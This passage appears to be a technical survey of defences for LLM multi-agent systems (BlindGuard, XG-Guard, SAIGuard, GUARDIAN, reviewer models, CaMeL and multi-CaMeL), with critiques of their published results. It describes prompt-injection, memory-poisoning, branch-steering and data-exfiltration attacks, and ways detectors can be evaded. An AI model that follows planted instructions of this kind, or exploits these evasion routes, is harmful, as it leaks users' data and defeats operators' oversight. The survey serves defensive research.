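Here x is the original embedding, ‖x‖ is its length, and ε is a list of random numbers from a normal distribution. Dividing ε by its length leaves only its direction, and α sets the noise's length relative to the embedding's. For example, the embedding (3, 4) has length 5, so with α = 0.5 the noise has length 2.5. If the random direction is (0.8, −0.6), the corrupted embedding is (3, 4) + (2, −1.5) = (5, 2.5).

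Cosine similarity measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For (3, 4) and (5, 2.5) it is 0.89. The noise in this example is at right angles to the original, which is a special case in two dimensions. In hundreds of dimensions, almost every random direction is nearly at right angles to any given embedding. With 384 numbers, a common size, the cosine between the two is typically only about 0.05. The corrupted embedding therefore has a length of about ‖x‖√(1 + α²), by Pythagoras's theorem, and its cosine similarity to the original is about 1/√(1 + α²). Miao and colleagues set α to 0.8, which gives a similarity of about 0.78. Almost all the artificial anomalies are therefore about equally far from the messages they came from.

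The corrupted agents receive the label 1 and the others 0. Miao and colleagues decided against training an ordinary classifier on these labels, because real attackers may differ from the artificial ones. They use contrastive training instead, which pulls agents with the same label together and pushes agents with different labels apart. For two agents i and j with the same label, the loss is

−log[ e^(s_ij/τ) / (e^(s_ij/τ) + Σ e^(s_ik/τ)) ],

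where s is the cosine similarity between two agents' z, the sum runs over the agents k with the other label, and τ is a constant. Suppose two normal agents have a similarity of 0.9, each has a similarity of 0.7 to two corrupted agents, and τ is 0.1. The loss is about 0.24. If training lowers the similarity to the corrupted agents to 0.2, the loss falls to about 0.002.

BlindGuard adds no noise at run time. An agent's anomaly score is its average similarity to all the agents in the discussion, with the sign reversed, so an agent unlike the others gets a high score. Suppose agents that argue for the same answer have a similarity of 0.9 and those that disagree have 0.2. If agent 1 disagrees with the other four after round one, it scores −(1 + 4 × 0.2)/5 = −0.36, counting its similarity of 1 to itself, and the others score −0.78, so agent 1 is clearly the most suspicious.

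The ranking reverses if the attack spreads. When agents 2 and 3 have also switched to C, the three agents arguing for C each score −0.64, and agents 4 and 5, which still have the right answer, each score −0.50. BlindGuard would then flag the honest agents first. The reversal would be less clear-cut with real messages, which contain more than an answer, but the score does depend on most agents being normal, so the defence has to find the attackers before they persuade a majority.

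### What takes the place of the labels

Steinwart, Hush and Scovel (2005), in *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection*, showed that looking for anomalies amounts to a classification problem. One class is the normal data. The other is a reference distribution, which represents where anomalies might be. Let q(x) be the density of normal data at a point x and μ(x) the density of the reference. If training uses ρ reference examples for each normal one, the most accurate classifier flags x when

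q(x) < ρμ(x).

Whether something counts as an anomaly therefore depends on μ as well as on how rare it is. For example, suppose 1% of an agent's normal replies take between 0.1 and 0.2 seconds, and 5% take between 10 and 20 seconds. If μ spreads anomalies evenly over time, the fast replies have a density of 10% per second and the slow ones 0.5% per second, so the slow replies look more anomalous. If μ puts equal weight on each doubling of the time, the densities are 1% and 5% per doubling, so the fast replies look more anomalous, even though the records are the same.

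Steinwart and colleagues regard training on artificial anomalies as well justified if the developer chooses the sampling method well. BlindGuard creates its artificial anomalies by adding noise of a fixed relative size to normal embeddings. Its contrastive loss differs from the classifier in the theorem, but the noise likewise defines what the detector should separate from normal behaviour.

A fluent, plausible attack probably looks quite different from this noise. If changing an argument from B to C moves the embedding mainly in one direction, random noise in 384 dimensions has on average only 1/384 of its squared length in that direction. The noise may also produce embeddings that no real sentence would have. A detector could then do well in training by learning to recognise embeddings of real text, which would not help it detect attacks written in good English and on topic.

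Miao and colleagues found misses of this kind. In one case, agents had to calculate the chance that a pupil would need to hand in his homework. BlindGuard missed malicious agents that stayed on topic and added plausible caveats, such as that substitute teachers often still collect homework. It also flagged honest agents that set out their calculations in an unusual way. Miao and colleagues accept that attacks designed to stay close to normal behaviour may get through. They also say that their method does not rely mainly on noise that is equally likely in all directions, but their formula draws the direction uniformly at random, which is hard to reconcile with that claim.

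One experiment suggests the problem may be less serious than it sounds. Miao and colleagues gave the attack agents the correct answer and told them to imitate its reasoning while arguing for the wrong one. BlindGuard's AUC against this attack averaged 78.6% over four types of graph, compared with 78.9% for ordinary prompt injection. However, the attackers only changed a prompt, and did not try many messages against the detector and keep the lowest-scoring ones, as a determined attacker might.

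#### How much the noise contributes

The amount of noise strongly affects the results. The table gives AUC in per cent on random graphs for prompt injection on CSQA and for PoisonRAG, a memory attack that plants misleading material in what the agents look up.

| α | Approximate similarity to the original | Prompt injection | PoisonRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 1.00 | 52.4 | 61.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 72.9 | 75.6 |
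| 0.5 | 0.89 | 73.8 | 80.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 75.1 | 82.7 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 62.7 | 68.9 |

The detector has nothing to learn when too little noise leaves the artificial anomalies almost identical to normal messages, and it learns little about subtler departures when too much noise makes the anomalies very easy to recognise. Miao and colleagues use a noise setting of 0.8 throughout, which is also the best of the five settings in both tests. If they chose it because of these results, they used labelled attacks to help choose the reference distribution, though any value from 0.3 to 0.8 would have worked reasonably well.

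Much of BlindGuard's performance comes from comparing each agent with the others rather than from the noise. Miao and colleagues also applied the scoring rule directly to the original embeddings, without training. On CSQA, this gave an average AUC of 69.8% for prompt injection, compared with 78.9% for the full method, and 72.6% for memory attacks, compared with 74.7%. The comparison between agents therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the full method's improvement over guessing for prompt injection and about nine-tenths for memory attacks.

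The untrained version did better in one of the eight tests, prompt injection on random graphs, with an AUC of 77.8% that no value of α in the table matches. Training with α = 0.03 reduced AUC almost to the level of guessing, so a poorly chosen reference distribution can evidently be worse than none.

### How close it comes to a supervised detector

Miao and colleagues treat G-Safeguard as an upper bound because it trains on labelled attacks. The table shows their main results, averaged over chains, trees, stars and random graphs, with agents running on GPT-4o-mini. The cells for the two defences give AUC, then ASR@3, all in per cent.

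| Attack | No defence (ASR@3 only) | BlindGuard | G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, CSQA | 41.9 | 78.9 / 24.9 | 99.7 / 19.1 |
| Prompt injection, MMLU | 37.6 | 85.2 / 21.8 | 98.9 / 18.5 |
| Prompt injection, GSM8K | 11.9 | 68.7 / 7.5 | 98.7 / 5.5 |
| Tool attack, InjecAgent | 44.1 | 86.3 / 14.8 | 99.6 / 6.8 |
| Memory attack, PoisonRAG | 22.8 | 82.7 / 8.4 | 99.7 / 3.9 |
| Memory attack, CSQA | 24.8 | 74.7 / 8.2 | 95.1 / 5.3 |

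BlindGuard's AUC ranges from 59.6% to 93.8% across the 24 combinations of attack and graph. It is above 80% in only 11 of them and exactly 80% in one, although Miao and colleagues describe BlindGuard as comparable to G-Safeguard in most cases, with an AUC above 80%. BlindGuard's average is 79%, compared with 99% for G-Safeguard. At these values, BlindGuard finds about 2.2 of the three attackers on average, and G-Safeguard finds nearly all of them.

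The difference in outcomes is smaller. ASR@3 averages 30% without a defence, 14% with BlindGuard and 10% with G-Safeguard, so BlindGuard achieves about four-fifths of G-Safeguard's reduction. This is a good result for a detector trained without attacks, and BlindGuard did better than G-Safeguard when G-Safeguard had trained on a different attack. The ASR@3 gap between the two defences was wider in all four tests where the agents ran on the weaker Qwen3-8B. On random graphs with prompt injection, ASR@3 was 75% without a defence, 46% with BlindGuard and 21% with G-Safeguard. A missed attacker probably does more damage when the other agents are easier to persuade.

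BlindGuard was weakest on GSM8K, possibly because a worked sum with one wrong number has nearly the same embedding as the correct version. On tool attacks, PREM, an older general-purpose unsupervised detector, equalled or exceeded BlindGuard's AUC in all four types of graph.

BlindGuard also benefits from flagging exactly as many agents as are under attack. When Miao and colleagues reduced the number of flags from three to two, in what appears to be the MMLU test, average ASR@3 rose from 22% to 28%. When BlindGuard flagged three agents but none was under attack, accuracy on CSQA questions in the prompt-injection set stayed between 88% and 90%, compared with 90% without a defence. False alarms would do more harm in a system whose agents have different jobs.

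### Anomalies made from other conversations

*Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the noise with text from other discussions. Its defence, XG-Guard, averages the agents' embeddings to obtain a "theme" for each discussion. It learns to match each agent with the theme of its own discussion and to separate it from the theme of another discussion chosen at random. For example, an agent from a discussion about foxes counts as an anomaly when paired with the theme of a discussion about tax. These artificial anomalies come from real messages, but using them assumes that an attacker resembles an agent in the wrong discussion.

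XG-Guard also embeds the individual tokens, the words and pieces of words in each reply. A reply that contains one malicious phrase may look normal as a whole, while the tokens in that phrase stand out. The final score for each agent is

sentence score + covariance × token score.

The covariance is positive if the two sets of scores tend to rise and fall together, and negative if one tends to rise as the other falls. Weighting the token scores by the covariance corrects for cases where a few unusual tokens have pulled the theme towards the attackers, which makes honest agents look abnormal. With a covariance of −0.5, a token score of 2 lowers an agent's total by 1. When Pan and colleagues replaced this weighting with a simple average, AUC on tool attacks fell from about 99% to 48%, slightly worse than guessing.

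The full version of XG-Guard had an average AUC of 95%, compared with 78% for BlindGuard in the same tests. Two of its 24 AUC values are below 90%, at 87.1% and 89.8%, although Pan and colleagues claim an AUC above 90% in every setting. ASR@3 averaged 30% without a defence, 17% with BlindGuard, 11% with XG-Guard and 10% with G-Safeguard. XG-Guard thus comes close to the supervised G-Safeguard without using attack labels, although it also flags exactly three agents.

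The highlighted tokens suggest one reason for this success. XG-Guard gives high scores to phrases such as "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details", which honest agents rarely need to say. But if the staged attackers use these phrases because they all received similar instructions, an attacker who argues well for a wrong answer would be harder to detect. A detector trained only on normal data can benefit from artefacts in staged attacks just as a supervised one can, because anything that appears only in the attacks will look abnormal.

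Pan and colleagues may also have used knowledge of the attacks when choosing their training settings. On CSQA, they use different settings for memory attacks and for prompt injection. A defender could not choose settings this way without knowing which attack to expect, unless normal discussions also differ between the two set-ups. It is unclear how much this contributed to the results.

### Learning to reproduce normal behaviour

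SAIGuard, released in June 2026, trains a model to compress and reproduce the states of agents in normal runs, without creating any artificial anomalies. It treats a large error in reproducing a state as a sign of an attack. It acts before an agent processes an incoming message, which is earlier than BlindGuard and XG-Guard act.

When a message arrives, SAIGuard combines its embedding with a description of the recipient's role, memory, tools and past interactions. A graph neural network estimates how the message would affect the other agents, and SAIGuard combines the agents' states into one. A decoder then reconstructs the individual and combined states. If the squared error for any agent or for the whole system exceeds a threshold calculated from normal runs, SAIGuard blocks the message or asks the sender to rewrite it. This approach still assumes that a decoder trained on normal runs will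 reconstruct attacks badly, which depends on the embedding and on how flexible the decoder is.

*SAIGuard* reports these average attack success rates, in per cent:

| Defence | Prompt injection | Tool attack | Memory attack | Altered messages between agents | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | 54.1 | 51.2 | 14.0 | 34.6 |
| BlindGuard | 12.5 | 28.1 | 39.8 | 0.8 | 20.3 |
| G-Safeguard | 9.4 | 18.1 | 39.7 | 2.3 | 17.4 |
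| XG-Guard | 9.1 | 17.5 | 39.0 | 0.5 | 16.5 |
| SAIGuard | 8.5 | 9.6 | 3.4 | 0.0 | 5.4 |

Most of SAIGuard's lead comes from memory attacks, where the three other defences all finish between 39% and 40%. That is close to the share of agents under attack, three in eight (37.5%), probably because the count of wrong agents includes the attacked ones. Cutting off an agent doesn't correct its own answer, so even a perfect detector would leave about three in eight agents wrong. SAIGuard replaces the malicious input, which lets those agents answer normally. Without the memory attacks, SAIGuard averages 6% and XG-Guard 9%, so replacing the input probably explains more of the overall lead than the detector does.

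In separate results on memory attacks, SAIGuard's detector caught 99.0% of the hazardous messages, and 98.4% of the messages it flagged were hazardous. But this may be an easier task than the one BlindGuard faces, because SAIGuard can inspect the malicious input itself, whereas BlindGuard has only the reply that an agent writes afterwards. An instruction to mislead other agents looks less normal than a well-written misleading answer. To use SAIGuard, the operator has to give it access to the agents' inputs.

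The case for simulating how a message spreads is weaker. It rests partly on a pilot study with six agents, in which an attack changed no agent's state by more than 3% but changed the combined state by 52%. *SAIGuard* interprets this as small effects accumulating across the system. If the combined state is an average, however, it cannot move further than the agent that moved most. In that case, the agents' original states must have mostly cancelled out, leaving an average less than 6% as long as the longest of them. The 52% would be large only because it is measured against that short average. Removing the simulation lowered the detector's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, from 98.7% to 96.0%, so the simulation helps, but most of the detector's performance does not depend on it.

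Rui Miao and Yixin Liu worked on BlindGuard, XG-Guard and SAIGuard, and all three studies use much the same attacks. The steady improvement from one to the next would be more convincing if an independent group confirmed it on different attacks.

### When normal records contain attacks

The experimenters staged their normal discussions, so they know that these contain no attacks. An operator who trains a detector on real logs cannot be sure of this. The logs may contain attacks that nobody noticed, and those are the attacks the operator most needs the detector to catch.

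The harm from unnoticed attacks in the training logs depends mainly on how often the same attack appears. Suppose a detector trains on 10,000 logged messages and 10,000 artificial anomalies, and the anomalies are spread evenly over 1,000 kinds of message, so there are ten of each kind. One kind is an attack that honest agents never send. If the logs contain five examples of it, the anomalies of that kind still outnumber them, and the detector learns to flag it. If the logs contain 100 examples, the detector learns to treat it as normal. A single unnoticed attack may therefore do little damage, but the detector can learn to accept an attack that has been repeated for months.

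Checking a sample of the logs may not reveal the problem. If a reviewer reads 300 random messages and finds no attacks, the true share of attacks is probably below 1%, because a 1% share would produce a clean sample only about 5% of the time. But 1% of 10,000 messages is 100, which is enough to hide the attack in this example. To show that the share is probably below 0.1%, the reviewer would have to read about 3,000 messages and find no attacks. An operator who avoids labelling attacks therefore still has a lot of work to do to confirm that the normal examples are normal.

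Unnoticed attacks in the training data affect each method differently. In BlindGuard, the attacker is labelled "normal", so the contrastive loss pulls its embedding z towards those of the honest agents around it. XG-Guard learns to match the attacker with the theme of the discussion. SAIGuard's decoder learns to reproduce the attack. A few bad runs barely change SAIGuard's threshold, because it uses the median error, but that doesn't help if the attack no longer produces a large error.

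Ordinary mistakes cause a related problem even in clean data. In normal discussions, many honest agents argue for a wrong answer. An attacker who does the same, without any telltale phrases, resembles behaviour that the detector has correctly learned to treat as normal, so more normal data would not solve the problem.

### When normal work changes

A detector can also become outdated while the agents are working properly. The operator might add a tool, rewrite the agents' instructions or give them a new type of task. Pan and colleagues warn that XG-Guard could become unstable if companies update the language models behind the agents without notice.

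Suppose a detector flags the 5% of normal messages that score above its threshold, and the scores of normal messages follow a Gaussian distribution. If a model update raises all of these scores by one standard deviation, the detector will flag about 26% of normal messages. An operator would soon notice so many false alarms, but might respond by raising the threshold, which would let more attacks through.

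BlindGuard and XG-Guard compare agents within the same discussion, so they should cope better with a change that affects all agents equally than SAIGuard, which compares each error with a fixed threshold from earlier runs. SAIGuard has the advantage when only one agent changes. If the operator moves agent 3 to a different model, or makes it the only agent that writes code, it may stand out from the others in every discussion. BlindGuard's false alarms on honest agents with an unusual style suggest that this risk is real. Quiz questions partly hide it because every agent has the same job.

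Retraining on recent records lets a detector follow changes in normal work. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) takes this approach further than the other defences by updating its detector during the agents' discussion. It represents each round of the discussion as a graph, compresses the messages and channels, tries to reconstruct them, and scores each agent by the reconstruction error. After every round, it trains further on the new graph, leaving out the agents it has already flagged.

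Zhou, Wang and Yang intend GUARDIAN to stop hallucinations (false statements that a model makes without any attacker) as well as deliberate attacks, so it does not have to solve the difficult problem of telling a malicious agent from a mistaken one. They tested it on four sets of questions and writing tasks, with agents running on models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and report higher accuracy than earlier defences with fewer calls to the language models.

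Updating during the discussion makes GUARDIAN less dependent on old records, but the new training data come from a discussion that may already be under attack. If GUARDIAN correctly flags agent 1 after the first round, the second round's data are cleaner. If it flags agent 4 by mistake, agent 1 stays as one of four agents instead of one of five, and the detector trains on its messages as normal behaviour. Zhou, Wang and Yang present continual training as a way to adapt to changing patterns of collaboration, but it can also make a missed attacker look more normal in each round.

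## Can a defence work without any training data?

GUARDIAN and the other detectors described so far learn from records of agents at work, whether or not those records contain attacks. Two kinds of defence need no such records. One gives a general language model written instructions for reviewing what the agents write. The other restricts what agents can do, so that text from an untrusted source cannot trigger a sensitive action. Both rely on language models that their developers trained on huge amounts of text, but the operator does not have to train a detector.

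Language models instructed to act as reviewers have given erratic results. Restricting what an agent can do is much more reliable against attempts to take over its tools, but it makes some tasks impossible and doesn't stop the agent from giving a persuasive wrong answer.

### Asking a language model to review the agents

Zhou and colleagues compared INFA-Guard with four defences that need no training:

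- Inspector adds an independent reviewer that reads the agents' messages and corrects them.
- Challenger lets the agents question each other's output.
- AgentSafe uses prompts to control which agents may receive sensitive data and to check that agents are who they claim to be.
- AgentXposed questions the agents, using a psychological model of personality called HEXACO, to uncover malicious intent. Its "Guide" version tries to steer a suspect back to the task, and its "Kick" version isolates the suspect.

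The table gives ASR@3 in per cent on random graphs. The average covers all ten combinations of five attack tests and two agent models. The last two columns compare the tokens that the defence's own language model reads and writes with those that the agents read and write.

| Defence | CSQA, GPT-4o-mini | CSQA, Qwen3-235B | Tool attacks, GPT-4o-mini | Tool attacks, Qwen3-235B | Average | Extra tokens read | Extra tokens written |
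|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 79.3 | 67.5 | 14.3 | 43 | 0% | 0% |
| Inspector | 26.9 | 76.3 | 24.3 | 4.7 | 29 | 227% | 75% |
| Challenger | 45.9 | 72.8 | 27.7 | 7.0 | 37 | 52% | 8% |
| AgentSafe | 55.6 | 75.8 | 12.0 | 0.3 | 36 | 36% | 1% |
| AgentXposed-Guide | 55.3 | 77.0 | 49.0 | 5.0 | 39 | 66% | 206% |
| AgentXposed-Kick | 49.0 | 78.0 | 50.3 | 7.7 | 40 | 65% | 207% |
| G-Safeguard (trained) | 31.7 | 26.3 | 13.1 | 7.3 | 16 | 0% | 0% |
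| INFA-Guard (trained) | 23.3 | 13.4 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 10 | 7% | 9% |

Inspector did slightly better than the trained G-Safeguard on CSQA when the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, but the two defences may not have been tested on the same questions. Inspector's majority-vote scores in this test, 69.2% and 73.1%, are consistent with a set of 26 or 52 questions but not with the roughly 60 used for most of the other results.

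With agents on Qwen3-235B, Inspector barely improved on no defence at all. Zhou and colleagues ran every defence's language model on GPT-4o, so the reviewer was unchanged and the cause must lie in the agents or in how the reviewer handled their messages. The attackers also ran on Qwen3-235B, and perhaps they wrote wrong arguments that GPT-4o accepted. Honest Qwen agents may also have ignored the corrections, or the reviewer may have handled the format of their replies poorly. After one round, ASR was already 46.5% with Inspector and 50% without it, so the reviewer had little effect from the start, rather than becoming less effective over later rounds.

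Gaps in GPT-4o's knowledge are probably not the whole explanation. INFA-Guard also relies on GPT-4o and did far better with the same Qwen agents, though its trained detector and its replacement of suspected attackers helped. GPT-4o may be much better at repairing a reply already flagged as suspect than at identifying suspect replies.

How well untrained defences work also depends on the kind of attack. On tool attacks, every untrained defence lowered ASR with both agent models, and AgentSafe's 0.3% with Qwen3-235B is the lowest figure in the table. In the other four tests, which score the agents on right and wrong answers, the untrained defences had a higher ASR than no defence in 13 of 40 comparisons. Three of these differences are two points or less, but AgentXposed-Kick roughly doubled the error rate of GPT-4o-mini agents on GSM8K, from 18% to 35.7%. The trained defences never did worse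 than no defence.

A likely reason is that an instruction hidden in a tool's result breaks a rule anyone could write in advance, such as "do not act on requests that come from a tool", whereas a reviewer can only catch a wrong quiz answer by knowing the right one or judging the arguments. A defence that isolates agents can also do harm by isolating honest ones, which leaves attackers with a larger share of the discussion.

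Inspector's reviewer reads more than twice as many tokens as the agents. GPT-4o also costs more per token than GPT-4o-mini, so the bill would rise proportionally more than the token count. The trained defences need GPT-4o rarely or not at all, so labelling their training data makes every later discussion cheaper.

#### Reviewers that read a policy

An operator can make the reviewer's job easier by writing a more specific policy. For the sales-report agent, this might be "company files may go only to people named by the user". The reviewer would compare each planned action with the user's request and the policy. It should let the agent send a copy to an auditor whose address the user supplied, and block copies to any other outside address. The operator can change the rule by editing a sentence, whereas a detector trained for one policy may need new training examples.

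With a written policy, the reviewing model judges whether something is allowed rather than whether it is an attack, which is often easier. The defence still depends on how well the model applies the policy to cases its author did not foresee. If a developer fine-tuned the model to follow policies, the defence also relies on labelled training examples, even though the operator did not have to produce them.

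### Diagnosing infection with personas

*Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (Ma, Yang and Zhang, 2026) presents a defence that looks for signs of infection in an agent's behaviour without asking a reviewer whether any particular message is malicious. The agents in the study discuss pictures. Each keeps an album of ten images, chooses one to talk about and passes it to its partner. The attacker alters an image so that agents tend to choose it and then produce harmful text. As the image passes between albums, the attack can reach every agent in the system.

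Before an agent talks to anyone else, the defence makes it hold conversations with itself under different personas, each with its own name, gender and personality. By default, it uses four personas in two pairs. One pair in a clean agent might discuss a beach and the other a bicycle, whereas both pairs in an infected agent are likely to choose the altered image and produce similar harmful text.

The defence measures this loss of variety in two ways. Retrieval entropy describes the choice of images:

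E = −Σ p(I) log p(I),

where p(I) is the share of conversations that used image I. With two conversations, E is 0 if both used the same image and log 2, or about 0.69, if they used different ones. Semantic diversity is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the conversations' embeddings. The defence flags an agent only if both measures are at or below their thresholds.

This defence requires no model training or labelled attacks. But Ma and colleagues set its thresholds from the scores of agents in clean systems, so it still needs runs known to contain no attacks, as BlindGuard does.

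In tests with 800 agents, the defence had a recall of 88% to 100% over eight versions of the attack, with a false-positive rate of 5.7% to 7.1%. Ma and colleagues also removed parts of the defence to see what each contributed:

| Version | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Identical personas, both measures | 22.9% | 18.8% |
| Different personas, image choice only | 96.7% | 12.3% |
| Different personas, text only | 91.3% | 7.5% |
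| Different personas, both measures | 95.4% | 6.8% |

The defence clearly needs different personas. The false-positive rate with image choice alone is about as expected, since two conversations that each choose at random from ten images pick the same one 10% of the time. The last two rows are harder to reconcile. An agent flagged on both measures must also be flagged on text alone, so adding the image measure cannot raise recall unless the thresholds or the simulated conversations changed between the tests.

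Ma and colleagues state that 70% of the 800 agents carried the altered image, but the published rates fit 240 infected agents and 560 clean ones, so 70% was probably the share of clean agents. An infection rate of either 30% or 70% is far higher than most operators would face. If only 1% of agents were infected, the full version's recall and false-positive rate would give a precision of about 12%, so about seven of every eight flags would be false alarms.

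A false alarm does relatively little harm here, because the defence removes images instead of agents. If the infection seems recent, the defence deletes the latest image. Otherwise it splits the album in half, repeats the diagnosis on each half, and keeps splitting any half that looks infected until the group has at most three images, which it then deletes. In a separate test, this procedure removed 97.7% of the altered images and kept 80.6% of the harmless ones. When the attack started from four of 128 agents, at most 5.5% of the agents ever became infected over 64 rounds. Running four personas took about twice as long as running one.

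The main doubt is whether the method works outside this setting. Ma and colleagues acknowledge they have not fully explored text-only systems or other kinds of task. In the five-agent case, honest agents should answer B under every persona, so a lack of variety would be a sign of competence. The method suits tasks where normal behaviour varies and the attack makes it uniform. An attacker who only wants the agents to believe something false does not need to make them all say it the same way.

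### Restricting what untrusted text can trigger

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and other institutions published in 2025, defends an agent without trying to recognise attacks. It builds on an earlier proposal by the programmer Simon Willison to divide the agent's work between two language models. A privileged model plans the task and never reads untrusted text, which goes instead to a quarantined model that has no tools.

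Suppose a user asks an agent to email a summary of the March sales report to the finance team, and an attacker has hidden an instruction in the report to send it to an outside address. The privileged model receives only the user's request and descriptions of the tools. It writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, with these steps:

1. Find the March sales report and store it as "report".
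2. Ask the quarantined model to summarise "report", and store the result as "summary".
3. Email "summary" to the finance team.

Software called an interpreter then runs the program. Even if the quarantined model follows the hidden instruction, it can only change the text stored as "summary". The program has no step that sends anything to an outside address, and the privileged model never receives the instruction that might have led it to add one. This property, called control-flow integrity, means that untrusted text can influence which of the planned branches the program takes but cannot add new actions.

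Separating the models does not protect the data used in a planned action. If the user asks the agent to send the summary to the contact named in the report, the program has to extract an address from the report, and an attacker can change that address. CaMeL's second layer deals with this. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter tags each value with its sources and the people who may read it, then checks the tags against a written security policy before each tool call. If the policy restricts summaries of the sales report to people entitled to read the report, the interpreter refuses to send the email to the attacker.

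The protection depends on accurate tagging. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that several features of Python, including the way programs handle errors, make it difficult to guarantee where information flows. In particular, CaMeL's interpreter can miss a dependence created by a condition. For example, a program might choose between two recipients according to a word in an untrusted file. Each recipient's address may come from a trusted list, but the choice between them depends on the file, and the interpreter can still leave the result marked as trusted.

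### What the restrictions cost

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of prompt-injection tests, while agents performed comparably on their tasks. Later measurements on harder tasks showed a larger loss in performance.

Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested CaMeL on 112 industrial maintenance tasks, such as listing the sensors that could reveal an overheating compressor. A coordinating agent delegated the work to four specialised ones. Giving every agent its own CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five language models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, which implies about 27 points for the other three. The tests included no security policies, so they measure only the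 effect of planning in advance. A policy that blocked some legitimate actions would reduce task completion further.

Most of the failures came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and finds it needs another can fetch it. A CaMeL agent can do so only if the privileged model anticipated the need and wrote a branch for it. The privileged model also has to know the format of each tool's output in advance, so Peters-Gill and colleagues added the formats to the tool descriptions. In other failures, an agent that was asked for data from one period received data from a nearby period, and the program continued anyway.

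Planning ahead is harder still for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to such agents by having the planner write branches for likely obstacles, such as a cookie banner or a failed click. Its programs averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks.

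Foerster and colleagues report that the adapted system retains up to 57% of the performance of a leading model. That figure counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. The 109 tasks used appear to be those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence. The protected version solved 28% of them on the first attempt. The reported 19% improvement for a small open model also comes from unequal attempts, with three for the protected version and one for the unprotected version. With one attempt each, the protected version would score about 22% and the unprotected version 24%.

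Some tasks remain impossible however well the planner anticipates obstacles. If a user asks an agent to do whatever is on a colleague's to-do list, the actions are specified in the untrusted text. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." The sentence is content if the user wants a summary, and a legitimate command if the user has asked the agent to follow the document. CaMeL does not need to distinguish these cases because it does not let the document determine the actions in either.

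### When protected agents talk to each other

CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. In a multi-agent system, an agent's "user" is often another agent, whose request may contain text from an untrusted source.

Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. One agent read the applicant database, where the experimenters had planted an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The coordinating agent included the resulting summary in an ordinary request asking a notification agent to send it to Julie. The notification agent's privileged model treated the whole request as trusted, including the planted instruction, and added a step that emailed the data to the attacker.

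Multi-CaMeL gives agents two separate channels, one for requests and one for data derived from a tool's output. Requests may not contain any of this data. It travels as named variables, which the receiving agent's program can use but its privileged model cannot read. In a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, an average of 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and none with multi-CaMeL. On the maintenance tasks, the extra separation reduced the share of completed tasks by another 3.2 percentage points.

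CaMeL's benefit depends heavily on the model. Without CaMeL, the attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5, so for GPT-5.5 these tests show lost tasks but no security gain. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, because attackers who adapted their methods in a large public competition had some success against every leading model they faced.

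Multi-CaMeL also assumes a hierarchy in which each agent takes requests from a single parent. Agents that debate as equals, as in the G-Safeguard and INFA-Guard experiments, have no such hierarchy, and extending the guarantee to them is still an open problem.

### Attacks that break no rule

Even a perfect extension of CaMeL would not help in the five-agent case. If the privileged model's program collects the five agents' answers and returns the most common one, it will return C, even though it carried out every step as planned and sent no data to anyone who shouldn't have it. Chang and colleagues distinguish attacks that change only the content of an agent's output from attacks that change its choice of tools. Four of the five attack tests in the INFA-Guard comparison count wrong answers, so CaMeL's guarantees would apply directly only to the fifth, which covers tool attacks.

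False information can also steer a program towards a harmful action that is already in its plan. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. In one of their attacks, an advertisement imitates a cookie banner. The program contains a legitimate step for dismissing such banners, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and goes to the attacker's website. Security policies are difficult to apply here because the effect of "click at this position" depends on what is at that position. Foerster and colleagues tried checking the screen against the page's code and asking a second model for confirmation, but versions of the attack got past both.

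The protection can also weaken over time. Chang and colleagues describe an attacker who gets a malicious rule into an agent's long-term memory. If the system later treats that memory as trusted, the rule can influence a new plan even though it came from an untrusted document. Preventing this requires controlling what enters the memory as well as checking each action.

### What the operator supplies instead of labels

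A prompted reviewer uses extra computation and depends on the reviewing model's judgement. Its instructions are quick to write, but an operator can tell little from them about how well the reviewer will perform. Inspector's ASR on CSQA nearly tripled when the same reviewer was used with different agents. An operator could have discovered this only by testing the reviewer on discussions with known attackers or known answers.

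CaMeL requires someone to describe each tool's output and decide who may receive which data, and users have to accept that some tasks will fail. But the person who decides who may read the payroll file doesn't need to have seen a prompt injection or be able to recognise one. These rules are a good substitute for labelled examples when an attack has to end in a forbidden action, but the operator still needs a detector or a reviewer to recognise attacks that end in a wrong answer.

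## How far can a few real labels go?

An operator may have a handful of confirmed attacks and thousands of unlabelled records. Several methods try to make up for the shortage of labels. These methods are good at finding more attacks of a kind somebody has already identified, but they help much less with kinds nobody has noticed.

### Pseudo-labelling

Zhou and colleagues suggest pseudo-labelling for INFA-Guard in only one sentence, without a procedure or a test. *Semi-supervised learning for marine anomaly detection on board satellites* (2025) describes a simple version. The developer trains a detector on the few labelled examples, uses it to predict labels for the unlabelled ones, and then retrains it on the real labels and the confident predictions together. *CRUPL* (2025) applies pseudo-labelling with a confidence threshold to cyber-attacks on electricity grids.

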